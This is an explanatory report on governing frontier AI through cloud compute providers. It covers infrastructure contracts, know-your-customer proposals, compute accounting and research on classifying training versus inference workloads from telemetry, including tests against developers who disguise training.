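# Compute governance through cloud providers: infrastructure contracts as a lever over frontier AI development

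## How AI developers obtain computing power and what a supplier can control

Compute governance is the use of computing power to control artificial intelligence. "Compute" means the specialised chips that train and run AI models, and the time spent using them. Training builds or changes a model, while inference runs a finished model to produce answers. At the largest scale, both need many thousands of chips. Most frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, rent these chips from a supplier, which gives the supplier some control over their work. A government could require the supplier to monitor, report on or stop a training run, and a supplier might also act on its own initiative if its contract allows.

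OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use, according to *AI Chip Owners*, a running estimate by the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Several of these suppliers are hyperscalers, companies that run very large data centres worldwide. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest hyperscalers held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

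Cloud providers usually sell infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the provider owns and runs the hardware and the customer runs its own software on it over a network. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) uses a wider term, "compute provider", for any firm that makes computing resources available for AI. The term includes companies that supply only their own AI divisions, since otherwise a large firm could escape oversight by calling its use internal. It excludes services that sell access to a ready-made model.

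### From chip designer to AI developer

A chip passes through several companies before a developer can use it. Nvidia designs most of the AI chips that hyperscalers buy, but Google is a large exception. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google gets around three quarters of its compute from chips it designs itself. Both companies outsource manufacturing, chiefly to the Taiwanese firm TSMC, which depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. The finished chips go into a data centre, a building with the power, cooling and network connections to run them. The owner of the chips may then rent them directly to a developer or to another cloud company that rents them out again, as Microsoft does with some of the capacity it sells.

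OpenAI's largest site, in Abilene, Texas, shows how many companies can be involved in supplying computing power. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026), OpenAI uses Nvidia chips there that Oracle owns, the computing equipment alone draws 824 megawatts, and the estimated capital cost is $31.2 billion. Crusoe, a former cryptocurrency-mining company, developed the site and operates it with power from the Texas grid and on-site gas turbines, according to Cleanview, which tracks such projects.

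| Link in the chain | At Abilene | What it could withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Nvidia | Further chips |
| Data-centre developer and operator | Crusoe | The building, power and cooling |
| Chip owner and cloud seller | Oracle | Use of the machines |
| AI developer | OpenAI | Access to the finished model |

These powers differ in speed and precision. Nvidia could hold back OpenAI's next cluster by refusing to sell chips, but the chips already in Texas would keep working. Crusoe could stop those chips within moments, but only by cutting power to a hall or a whole building. Oracle is better placed than either because, as the cloud seller, it controls the network path customers use to send instructions to the chips, and it can close that path to one customer without interrupting others. This is the main reason oversight proposals focus on cloud sellers.

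### Why regulators look at compute

Besides compute, AI development depends on data, algorithms and human talent, and a government could in principle try to control any of them. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that compute is the most governable input because outsiders can detect it, its holder can deny others access to it, anyone can measure it, and few firms supply it. They grade each input on these four properties, and compute gets high marks on all four while the other inputs get no high marks. The grades are judgements rather than formal measurements, but the reasoning behind them is easy to check.

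Excludability matters most for a cloud provider. Data and algorithms are information, and once published, anyone can copy them at almost no cost. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption method. A chip is a physical object that can do only a limited amount of work, and while one customer is using it, another cannot. Whoever possesses the chip can cut off access to it, most crudely by unplugging it.

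Large clusters are also hard to hide. Epoch AI's researchers find them by looking for chillers and cooling towers on satellite images, then check the sites against building and air permits. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) reports that in November 2025 they were tracking 13 large American sites with about 15 per cent of all the AI compute delivered worldwide in the preceding years. Epoch AI's *Methodology* states that the owner and the user of the chips may remain unclear. Satellite images of cooling equipment also don't show whether the machines inside are training a model, answering customers' questions or doing something other than AI. Only those who run the machines, such as a cloud provider, or their customer can confirm which.

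Measurement begins with the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The total number of operations in a training run gives its size, and the number per second gives the speed of a machine, so that

operations = number of chips × peak speed per chip × seconds × share of peak speed achieved.

Legislators can base rules on the total number of operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, places additional requirements on models that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024, *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*). The chips at Abilene have a combined peak of about 2 × 10²¹ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and at that speed they would pass the threshold in under an hour and a half. Several hours is more realistic, because real training reaches only part of the peak and often uses longer numbers. Even so, hardware has far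 outgrown a threshold that covered three or four models in early 2024.

Regulating AI development through intermediaries is practical because there are few suppliers. Banks already follow know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which require them to verify customers' identities and keep records, and far fewer firms can host a frontier training run than can offer bank accounts. Heim, Fist and colleagues build on this comparison, proposing that providers should secure their systems, keep records, verify customers' activities and enforce rules.

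Advocates of governing AI through compute acknowledge that the approach has weaknesses. Better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for any given ability. Some specialised models also need relatively little. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, less than a hundredth of the European threshold. Training will be harder to detect if developers learn to spread it over many data centres. A finished model can run on a small number of chips, so a provider that could have stopped the training may be unable to stop someone from running a leaked copy. Control through compute therefore suits large training runs at the frontier, and is less useful the further an activity is from them.

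### What an infrastructure contract contains

Two published contracts show how differently a supplier and a customer can divide control. Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2026), posts a standard customer agreement that anyone can accept by clicking a button. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, signed by the two chief executives in May 2025, was negotiated, and CoreWeave later filed a redacted copy with the US securities regulator. The AWS terms show what a provider writes when nobody bargains with it, but they are a poor guide to what Amazon may do to Anthropic, because a developer that commits billions of dollars will also negotiate.

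Cloud contracts usually set capacity, price and term in order forms separate from the master agreement. Under CoreWeave's master agreement, which governs every order, a customer can reserve exclusive use of a stated amount and type of computing equipment. *OpenAI expands CoreWeave tie-up with new $4 billion cloud deal* (Ludlow, 2025) reported that OpenAI would pay up to $4 billion through 2029 under one order. By September 2025, CoreWeave (2025) put the total value of its contracts with OpenAI at about $22.4 billion.

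Commitments of this size are often non-cancellable, so the customer pays whether or not it uses the capacity. Drawing on Anthropic's share prospectus, Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company has promised at least $475 billion in future cloud purchases and owes much of it regardless of use. Such a promise ties the customer to the supplier, but the supplier also comes to depend on the income. For example, if CoreWeave suspends service to OpenAI under a court order, OpenAI generally stops owing fees for the lost service, unless its own breach of contract was the sole cause.

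CoreWeave's agreement with OpenAI gives the provider almost no power over dangerous work through its acceptable use policy, the list of things a customer may not do. OpenAI must follow the policy, but if it breaks the policy or uses the service unlawfully, CoreWeave's sole remedy is an indemnity, under which OpenAI covers the cost of claims that third parties bring. The same clause expressly denies CoreWeave the right to terminate for such use, and another clause omits the policy from its list of documents whose violation counts as a material breach. A safety rule written into the policy would therefore give CoreWeave no right to halt a training run, and at most a claim for money.

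The two documents differ most on suspension, a temporary stop. AWS may suspend a customer immediately on notice for any material breach, or if it reasonably determines that the customer's use poses a security risk, could expose AWS or anyone else to liability, or could be fraudulent. CoreWeave may suspend OpenAI without OpenAI's agreement only for unpaid and undisputed bills, a court or law-enforcement order that expressly requires it, a legally binding demand from a regulator with authority over CoreWeave, or events outside CoreWeave's control (force majeure). Force majeure includes "government actions or restrictions" as well as wars and natural disasters. CoreWeave must also help OpenAI challenge a court or law-enforcement order if OpenAI wishes.

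Either side may terminate the CoreWeave agreement if the other becomes insolvent or fails to cure a material breach after a period of notice. CoreWeave must then generally keep the service running through a transition period, the length of which is redacted in the public copy. The published text does not give CoreWeave a right to terminate for convenience, which means ending the contract after notice without showing that the other side broke it. AWS has that right on 30 days' notice. It may also terminate immediately to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities". Because this wording covers requests as well as orders, AWS could cut off a customer at an official's request even if the official had no statute to rely on.

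Both agreements restrict what the provider may look at. AWS may use a customer's content only as needed to provide the service or obey the law. CoreWeave may not examine OpenAI's data unless the law compels it to. It may keep statistics on its own performance, such as how much of the capacity is in use, as long as nobody could work out OpenAI's data from them.

### Legal duty, contractual right and physical ability

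A provider's power over a customer can come from the law, the contract or possession of the machines. People often confuse these three sources.

A provider must carry out a legal duty, but it can choose whether to use a contractual right, and it may prefer to keep its customer. AWS's standard terms, for example, allow it to suspend a risky customer but don't require it to. Laws already require compute providers to detect and report child sexual abuse material, and a law on frontier training could work the same way. Contracts allow for such duties, as the clauses on orders and binding demands show, so a customer-friendly agreement would do little to obstruct a government with clear legal authority.

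A cloud provider can physically shut off a customer's machines even when its contract gives it no right to do so. That would breach the contract, but the training run would stop long before a court considered the matter. The deterrent is the damages the provider could owe, which vary with the contract. AWS's standard terms exclude liability for the unavailability of its services and cap most other claims at the previous twelve months' fees. The cap in CoreWeave's agreement with OpenAI does not apply to wilful misconduct, and OpenAI's lawyers would surely argue that this includes a deliberate and wrongful shutdown.

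These powers are sometimes split between firms. At Abilene, Crusoe can cut the electricity and Oracle can cut the network connection. A legal duty might fall on either of them or on neither.

Four questions therefore help in judging any particular arrangement:

1. Who holds the right to act? It may be the provider, a government that can give the provider orders, or nobody, in which case only physical ability remains.
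2. What triggers the right? An unpaid bill is easy to prove. "Unsafe" training is a matter of dispute, and a provider that must defend its decision in court will hesitate over it.
3. What can the holder know? A right to stop a forbidden training run is worth little to a provider that cannot tell training from inference, or may not look.
4. What can the customer do next? It might go to court, shift the work to another supplier or build a data centre of its own. OpenAI has several suppliers to turn to, but spare capacity on this scale is scarce: in 2024 Sastry and colleagues found that even companies with budgets in the billions waited months or years for large orders.

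## The proposal to give compute providers oversight duties

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips over the internet. American cloud companies had no duty to check who was renting them. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed to close this gap by applying know-your-customer (KYC) rules to the largest users of compute. The scheme would also cover American developers, so that the government would learn early about unusually powerful models. Microsoft had already called for KYC in AI, so at least one large provider seemed willing to take part.

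### A customer check above a compute threshold

The duty would begin once a customer's total use of compute passed a threshold, set as a number of operations. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the amount used for models such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. Only a handful of models had needed that much, and a company that could spend such a sum could also afford the paperwork. The government would review the threshold regularly with industry. It might lower the threshold as better algorithms achieved the same results with less compute, or raise it as society became better at handling the risks. The scheme would leave out smaller specialised models, some of which already raised concerns about chemical and biological weapons, because monitoring every model would burden industry and give officials more information than they could use.

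Providers could apply the threshold without looking at a customer's code or data, since they already count chip-hours for billing and can convert them into operations. They also know about most large orders in advance, because customers negotiate purchases worth tens of millions of dollars with sales staff. For customers whose use grows gradually, Egan and Heim proposed warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access. But the count is only a rough guide to the size of any one model, because experiments and repeated attempts can bring a project's total compute to between two and four times that of the training run.

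The provider would collect the customer's incorporation documents, the names of its directors, and details of key staff and "beneficial owners", the people who control the company or own at least a quarter of it. It would record these individuals' dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and official identity numbers. The provider would check the information against government registries, ask what the compute was for, and look into anyone the customer sublet it to. It would then watch for changes, such as a customer appearing to train a model after saying it was only running a finished one.

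The provider would keep most of this information, and would report a customer to a new unit in the US Commerce Department only if the customer matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. Possible warning signs include being on a sanctions list or the Entity List (foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled American technology), strong ties to a country of concern, unclear funding, and a request for far more compute than current leading models need. The last sign would also flag legitimate companies, since frontier developers often order much more compute for a new model than they used for the previous one. If a customer broke the scheme's rules, the government could order the provider to pause or end its service.

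Egan and Heim preferred this approach to a complete ban on renting controlled chips to China, which a bill in Congress had proposed in July 2023. They argued that a ban would lose American companies business and encourage China to develop its own chips or rent elsewhere. They recommended a narrower export rule, under which providers would need a licence to supply above-threshold compute to organisations on the Entity List. They also considered regulating cloud access more precise than controlling chip sales. Once a chip has left the country, the US government cannot take it back or control its use, and the buyer can combine it with others. A cloud provider can measure the total computing power a customer uses and cut it off at any moment. These controls depend on the provider being subject to American law. If the chips are in a foreign data centre whose owner won't cooperate, cloud access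 is no easier to control than an exported chip.

### Four capacities

The following year Heim and colleagues, including Egan, made the customer check part of a broader set of duties. They described four ways a provider can support regulation: securing, record keeping, verifying and enforcing. Rules on developers would remain in place, and providers would help governments apply them. For example, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report their own large training runs to the Commerce Department but specified no way of checking the reports. Officials could check them against providers' records.

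Securing means protecting models, data and trade secrets from theft or sabotage. The provider guards the building, keeps its systems up to date and isolates customers from one another. A regulator would set the security standard, as American regulators already do for data centres that hold health or defence data, but would not need information about individual customers. One aim is to prevent hackers from stealing a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that anyone would need to run a copy. Heim and colleagues judge that good current practice stops most opportunistic attackers but is almost certainly inadequate against government-backed hacking groups. Developers also have to take security measures, since they control their own employees' access.

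For record keeping, the provider stores information that it mostly collects already, such as who rented which machines and for how long. Officials might receive anonymous totals showing how the country uses compute, and obtain details about a particular customer only under a warrant or a specific regulation. If an AI system malfunctioned and caused large financial losses, investigators could use the records to trace who trained and operated it, even if the developer's own files were poor.

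Verifying takes more effort, because the provider has to check a customer's claims about its identity, its work or its compute use. For example, if a developer says it spent its compute on several small models, none large enough to report, the provider compares this claim with the actual usage and alerts the regulator if the two don't match. The regulator may also ask for a check if it suspects someone has trained a large model in secret. Providers can confirm a company's identity and total usage with existing methods, but telling one kind of work from another is technically harder.

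Providers would enforce the rules by limiting or withdrawing compute. A provider might refuse to begin a very large order until the developer proved that it had told the government about the planned training run. It could also slow or restrict some of a customer's work while officials investigated. The provider would report violations to the regulator. The regulator could also order the provider to act on other evidence, such as intelligence from law enforcement, so a provider might have to cut off a customer without having found anything wrong itself.

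Heim and colleagues add that providers could write safety conditions into their terms of service and enforce them without waiting for a new law. But a large customer can negotiate away the provider's right to suspend service when it breaks such conditions, as CoreWeave's agreement with OpenAI shows. Compulsory enforcement would need legislation. In 2024, no explicit US legal authority required providers to stop a foreign customer from training a model that might later be used maliciously, and the existing powers to restrict foreign customers did not cover domestic ones. Heim and colleagues wanted formal rules on when a developer may use compute at a given scale, with a way for the developer to appeal.

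The duties would also apply to companies that develop AI in their own data centres, such as Google and Meta. In 2023, Egan and Heim had left open whether the duties should cover such companies.

### The comparison with banks, airlines and telecoms companies

Governments already use private companies to apply rules to those companies' customers. Airlines keep passenger records, verify identities and refuse boarding for specified violations. Some countries require telecoms companies to retain data on customers' activities for a fixed period. Banks check their customers' identities and report suspicious transactions. Compute providers are in a similar position, since they control access to something that customers cannot easily obtain elsewhere and already hold many of the relevant records. They are also few enough for a regulator to get to know each one well.

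The history of banking rules shows how oversight duties for compute providers might fail. According to Egan and Heim, American regulators did not enforce the reporting duties in the Bank Secrecy Act between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985. Because banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers split their payments into smaller ones, a practice known as structuring. A developer could similarly divide a training run among several accounts or providers to stay below a reporting threshold.

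Heim and colleagues think that frontier developers would find it difficult to evade the threshold by splitting a training run among suppliers. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times the compute of the last. If the threshold is just above the current generation, a developer would have to divide the next training run among more than ten suppliers, each with a very large cluster. The argument is weaker for a model only slightly above the threshold, because a developer could split its training between two suppliers. The threshold would also have to rise over time, because as clusters like the one at Abilene become common, a rule meant for a handful of customers would cover many more.

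The comparison with banks fails on the question of what providers should look for. Banks can rely on laws that define money laundering and on official lists of people they may not serve, but there is no settled list of forbidden AI workloads. Most of Egan and Heim's warning signs concern who the customer is, and Heim and colleagues leave it to governments to decide who may train what. A provider could recognise a company under sanctions but would have little basis for calling a well-known customer's training run dangerous.

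Compute providers also have far fewer and larger customers at the frontier than banks do. A bank can close one of its millions of accounts with little effect on its income, whereas a single developer can be worth billions of dollars to a cloud provider, as OpenAI is to CoreWeave. A provider has much more to lose by reporting such a customer, and a mistaken interruption would cost far more than a delayed payment. But a provider with few customers can investigate each one thoroughly, as banks do with their riskiest clients.

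### Objections and replies

AI developers guard their methods and data closely, and many would object to a supplier that reports on them. Heim and colleagues reply that the scheme needs only high-level information, and that reporting could be limited to cases where providers have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. They add that European privacy law protects individuals more strictly than companies such as frontier developers. This is only partly reassuring, because the files that Egan and Heim propose would contain the home addresses and birth dates of owners and key staff. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites an American think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, which argues that KYC for cloud providers is incompatible with other regulation, including privacy rules.

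Michelle Nie, a visiting fellow at the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, rejects the charge of surveillance in *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (Issues in Science and Technology, spring 2026). Nie argues that banks already collect customers' details and report suspicious activity, and that KYC would likewise leave the content of cloud users' work private. The comparison is a good defence of identity checks but a weaker one of continuous monitoring, because banks look at the transactions themselves to decide what is suspicious.

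Reports about foreign customers raise another legal problem because the European Court of Justice has overturned two agreements on transferring personal data to the United States. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could instead report to the government of the allied country where the customer is based, and that government could then share some information with the US government.

The scheme might also harm competition, because large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones. American financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on compliance with financial-crime rules in 2022. Egan and Heim expect a much lighter burden for compute, since only a few wealthy providers and their biggest customers would face the checks. A small cloud company would have no compliance costs until it sought its first frontier developer as a customer, when it would need a compliance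 system to compete. Heim and colleagues therefore want the technical tools for verification to be widely available.

Competition law could obstruct the scheme. To catch a customer that splits its work between providers, those companies must share information with their competitors, which American antitrust law may restrict. Egan and Heim point to a precedent from 2014, when the US authorities said that properly designed arrangements for sharing information about cyber threats were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They also suggest private set intersection, a technique that lets two companies find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest.

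Customers could also avoid the checks by renting abroad, as some Chinese companies already do. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, describes how the Shanghai start-up INF Tech used about 2,300 advanced Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre, and how Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000. Renting chips inside the United States was also legal, but Tan thinks Chinese companies probably preferred other countries because Washington can gather intelligence more easily at home. If so, possible surveillance was influencing where customers rented before any KYC rule existed.

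Both papers respond to this problem by proposing international coordination modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries founded in 1989 to set standards against money laundering. Most governments want to stop terrorists from moving money, but some may see light supervision of AI as a way to attract data centres. The United States and its allies could also refuse to sell advanced chips to countries that do not adopt the checks. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that this might damage the American chip industry and would work only while the United States and its partners make the best chips. Tan adds that the cost of vetting customers could lead foreign data centres to choose Chinese chips, although China currently has few to export.

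Finally, a provider may supervise a company poorly if it profits from that company's success. Heim and colleagues accept that providers with close ties to a developer, and companies that supply their own compute, have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. Their remedies include inspections by the regulator, whistleblower schemes and revocable operating licences. They would also consider using antitrust law to limit the partnerships, and creating a register of chip sales to help officials check whether providers had declared all their clusters. These measures would return much of the oversight work to the government, which would need its own experts. Tan notes that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, already has trouble enforcing the rules on hardware.

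### Later proposals and criticism

Later papers build on these two. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) uses their reporting and KYC duties in its recommendations for a treaty. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes further and makes KYC part of a system for pausing AI development worldwide, which could also include chips that automatically log large-scale use. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that providers calculate how many operations each customer uses and report the totals to BIS or accredited auditors twice a year. These reports would cover all customers, whereas Egan and Heim wanted reports only on those matching a high-risk profile.

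Others have tried to extend the idea to inference, which Egan and Heim left aside. A developer can now improve a model's results by using more compute each time it runs, so a threshold for training alone may miss some of the risk. Under a proposal in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), cloud providers would tell regulators when the compute used to run a model exceeded the compute used to train it by a set margin, unless the user was a trusted party or had authorisation. *Beyond Training* (2026) agrees that providers can act as intermediaries for inference but expects customers to be harder to check than in training, because inference consists of huge numbers of small requests, many generated by software, instead of long jobs from a few identifiable customers. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* also questions whether dangerous uses would take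 enough compute to stand out.

Some critics doubt that cloud providers can see enough of AI development. *Beyond Training* reports the argument that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make control through cloud providers partly obsolete because their users do not depend on a few cloud companies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies incomplete records as the main limitation of monitoring by providers, because each sees only its own customers and none sees the chips that developers keep on their own premises. Heim and colleagues propose extending the duties to in-house compute, but this would account for those chips only if the developers reported honestly on themselves.

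Egan's emphasis has also changed. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) argues that the United States should promote its compute abroad while keeping the most advanced training at home and in closely allied countries. Egan still supports export controls and wants them better enforced, but warns that relying too heavily on restrictions could alienate allies and encourage rival suppliers. The plan includes technology that protects customers' privacy, to reassure partner countries that worry about depending on American infrastructure.

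A few months before the US government changed its export rules, Nie found that American cloud providers still had no binding obligation to verify their customers. Nie's main example is Shenzhen University's use of restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud, which was discovered only because Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents. Tan is more cautious about cloud controls but recommends a design close to the 2023 proposal if Congress adopts them, with strict checks on companies on the Entity List and their affiliates, and audits when a customer's compute passes a threshold. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That requirement depends on where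 a customer is based and does not give providers the wider role in supervising American developers that Egan and Heim proposed.

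## What a provider can tell about a customer's workload

A compute provider can estimate how much computing a customer has done, and it can often tell whether a large job is training or inference. Without the customer's code and data, it cannot tell what the customer trained a model on or what the model can do. These limits determine which oversight duties a provider could carry out.

### The records a provider already holds

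Providers collect much of the relevant data for ordinary business reasons, such as billing, allocating machines and finding faults. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and found that they often analysed network traffic and chip activity to understand customers' workloads and improve their services. The table below, based on their account, shows what each kind of record can indicate.

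| Record | What it indicates | Does the provider usually have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips reserved, and the network linking them | Whether the customer could run a large training job at all | Yes, from setting up the machines |
| Hours of use | The most computing the customer could have done | Yes, for billing |
| Power draw and traffic between machines | How hard the machines are working, and which of them share a job | Yes, for maintenance |
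| Activity of each chip's processor and memory | Training tends to keep it steady, while inference usually varies | Some providers collect it |
| Code, training data and settings | What the customer is actually doing | No |

A provider can screen customers most quickly by the size of their orders. A customer that reserves tens of thousands of AI chips on a high-speed network is much more likely than others to be planning a large training run, and the length of the reservation limits how big the run can be. Few customers rent this much, so a provider could ignore nearly all the jobs on its machines and examine the rest closely.

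A provider has a harder time getting readings from individual chips when a customer rents "bare metal", meaning whole machines on which the customer runs all the software. The provider still controls the network and the power supply, so it can measure traffic and power use from outside the machines.

A provider may also need permission to use its data to infer what type of work a customer is doing. CoreWeave's agreement with OpenAI, for example, allows CoreWeave only statistics on its own performance. Inferring the type of work from those statistics is a different use, and OpenAI might object. Heim and colleagues think providers would need to explain in their terms of service what data they collect and how they use it.

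### Counting operations

A provider can estimate how many operations a customer has used, which Heim and colleagues call "compute accounting". It multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the seconds of use and their utilisation (the average share of peak speed they achieve). The European Commission (2025) gives developers the same formula in its guidelines on general-purpose models. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes that providers take the figures from their billing records and logs of who was assigned which machines.

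Suppose a customer rents 100,000 chips for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. Each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about that of Nvidia's H100 with 16-bit numbers, and the customer achieves 40 per cent utilisation. The total is then

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations.

The provider knows the number of chips and the rental period from its own records, and the peak speed from the manufacturer's data sheet. Utilisation is much less certain. At 30 per cent the total would be 2.3 × 10²⁶, and at 50 per cent 3.9 × 10²⁶. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, puts the usual range for training language models at 20 to 60 per cent, which would give a total between 1.6 × 10²⁶ and 4.7 × 10²⁶.

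This uncertainty doesn't affect whether the example passes the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, because even the lowest estimate is more than fifteen times as high. It does matter for a smaller customer. About 3,200 of the same chips running for 90 days would perform roughly 0.75 × 10²⁵ operations at 30 per cent utilisation, 10²⁵ at 40 per cent and 1.25 × 10²⁵ at 50 per cent. The provider's billing records would be identical in all three cases, so they would not show whether the developer had reached the threshold. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will do so. The Commission has been able to enforce this duty with fines since August 2026.

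A provider's estimate is therefore a good reason to ask a developer near the threshold for its utilisation figures, but it is weak evidence that the developer broke the law. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30 per cent in developers' own estimates, which would cover the whole range from 30 to 50 per cent utilisation in this example.

Utilisation also affects when a customer crosses a threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since rescinded, set its reporting threshold for most models at 10²⁶ operations. The customer with 100,000 chips would reach that total after 23 days at 50 per cent utilisation and after 39 days at 30 per cent. A rule can avoid depending on utilisation by counting hardware capacity instead of operations performed. US export controls already rate chips by capacity, using total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's speed with the number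 of bits in each operation.

Providers can narrow the range by measuring what the chips do. Chips contain counters that record the instructions they carry out, and traffic and power readings provide further evidence. But a standard monitoring tool can show 100 per cent utilisation for a chip that was always busy, even if it worked far below its peak speed. Power use also doesn't rise in exact proportion to the number of operations, so a provider would have to calibrate its estimates for each type of chip.

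A provider's estimate can also be wrong because it may not know whether the customer is using 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, and chips typically work about twice as fast with 8-bit ones. When different jobs share a chip, Erben and colleagues recommend assuming the shortest format in use, and so the highest peak speed. This may overstate the total computation, but it makes the provider less likely to miss a large run.

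### From a customer's total to a model's total

Even a perfect count of a customer's operations would not give a model's size as the law measures it, because the customer may have divided those operations among several models or used some to serve users. The count is only an upper limit on the operations used in any single job with that provider.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer must count computing used to generate private synthetic training data, even if it later discarded most of the data. It may leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of separate models that score answers. A provider has no record of which of these purposes its chips served, and the same chips may serve several in one day.

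Developers can make a second estimate from the design of the model. For many language models,

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

The computation used to train a model can be estimated from its number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers in the model, and the number of tokens, or pieces of text, it processes. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, this formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, while a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵. A provider usually cannot make this estimate because developers often keep the size of their models and training datasets secret.

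Regulators could compare the two estimates with the provider's records. Erben and colleagues found this feasible but imprecise, since the two methods can differ by a factor of two even when nobody is cheating. They suggest treating a more than tenfold gap as implausible. The comparison could therefore expose a developer that concealed most of a huge run, but not one that understated its total by 20 per cent to stay below a threshold.

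### Telling training from inference

Workload classification means working out what kind of job a customer is running. A provider can do this with simple rules or with a machine-learning model trained on known jobs. Large training runs are recognisable because they use many chips at a fairly constant rate, the chips exchange data in regular patterns, and little data passes between the cluster and the internet. Chip use for inference usually varies with user demand.

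Developers have often used numbers with more bits for training than for inference, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers this an unreliable way to tell the two apart because some developers already train large models with 8-bit numbers. A provider could test this more directly by checking whether a model's parameters are changing in the chip's memory, as they must during training. Heim and colleagues found that providers could not yet do this in 2024, and the 2025 paper estimated that it might become feasible within three years.

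Early experiments in classifying workloads were promising, but were done under easier conditions than real monitoring. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that distinguished AI workloads with 95 per cent accuracy, using a public dataset of more than 3,000 jobs on AI chips. They caution that researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves on a few types of hardware, and that a 5 per cent error rate might be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer.

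Two research teams published more demanding measurements in 2026. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work on nine models of Nvidia chip. Once a second, they read nine built-in measurements, including power, temperature and memory use, none of which reveals a customer's code or data. Their classifier distinguished training from other work 98.2 per cent of the time. It was also at least 99.4 per cent accurate on undisguised work when they tested it on types of chip they had left out when developing it.

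In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped an external probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. The method distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, including on previously unseen models. Training was easy to recognise largely because the chip's power use changes when it updates the model's parameters.

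Even a classifier this accurate can produce many false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier mistook other work for training about 3 per cent of the time. If the same rates applied to 1,000 jobs, of which ten were undeclared training runs, the provider would probably catch all ten but also flag about 30 other jobs, so three in four alarms would be false. A provider could manage this by applying the classifier only to its largest customers, asking them in advance what they planned to run and investigating any mismatch. This would be much easier to justify than shutting jobs down automatically based on the classifier alone. Heim and colleagues recommend a similar process.

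Both experiments were far smaller than a frontier training run. Rahman and Tajdari used machines with up to eight chips, whereas a frontier cluster has tens of thousands. They found that training was easier to detect on several chips than on one, because the chips exchange data in distinctive patterns. These patterns may also help with detection at a larger scale, but somebody would still have to test this in a working data centre.

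Another approach is to measure a whole building's power use. During ordinary large-scale training, the chips alternate about once a second between calculating and exchanging results, which makes their power use rise and fall together. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, developed a method to detect this rhythm even as its speed drifts. They tested it only on simulated power data, where it detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training in five-minute periods, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Other work with a similar rhythm would also trigger it.

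### Customers that hide their work

A customer that wants to avoid oversight could disguise training as something else. All three teams tested their methods against disguises of their own. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier was right 92.2 per cent of the time on average in tests with disguises that were new to it. This average includes cases where the evader knew how the classifier worked, and the most successful disguise in those cases escaped it more than half the time. Gargiulo and Kulp's detector caught at least 99 per cent of training under three of their four disguises. It caught between 48 and 88 per cent under the fourth, depending on the model, until they added a rule aimed at that disguise. The improvement is therefore little evidence of how the detector would handle an unfamiliar one.

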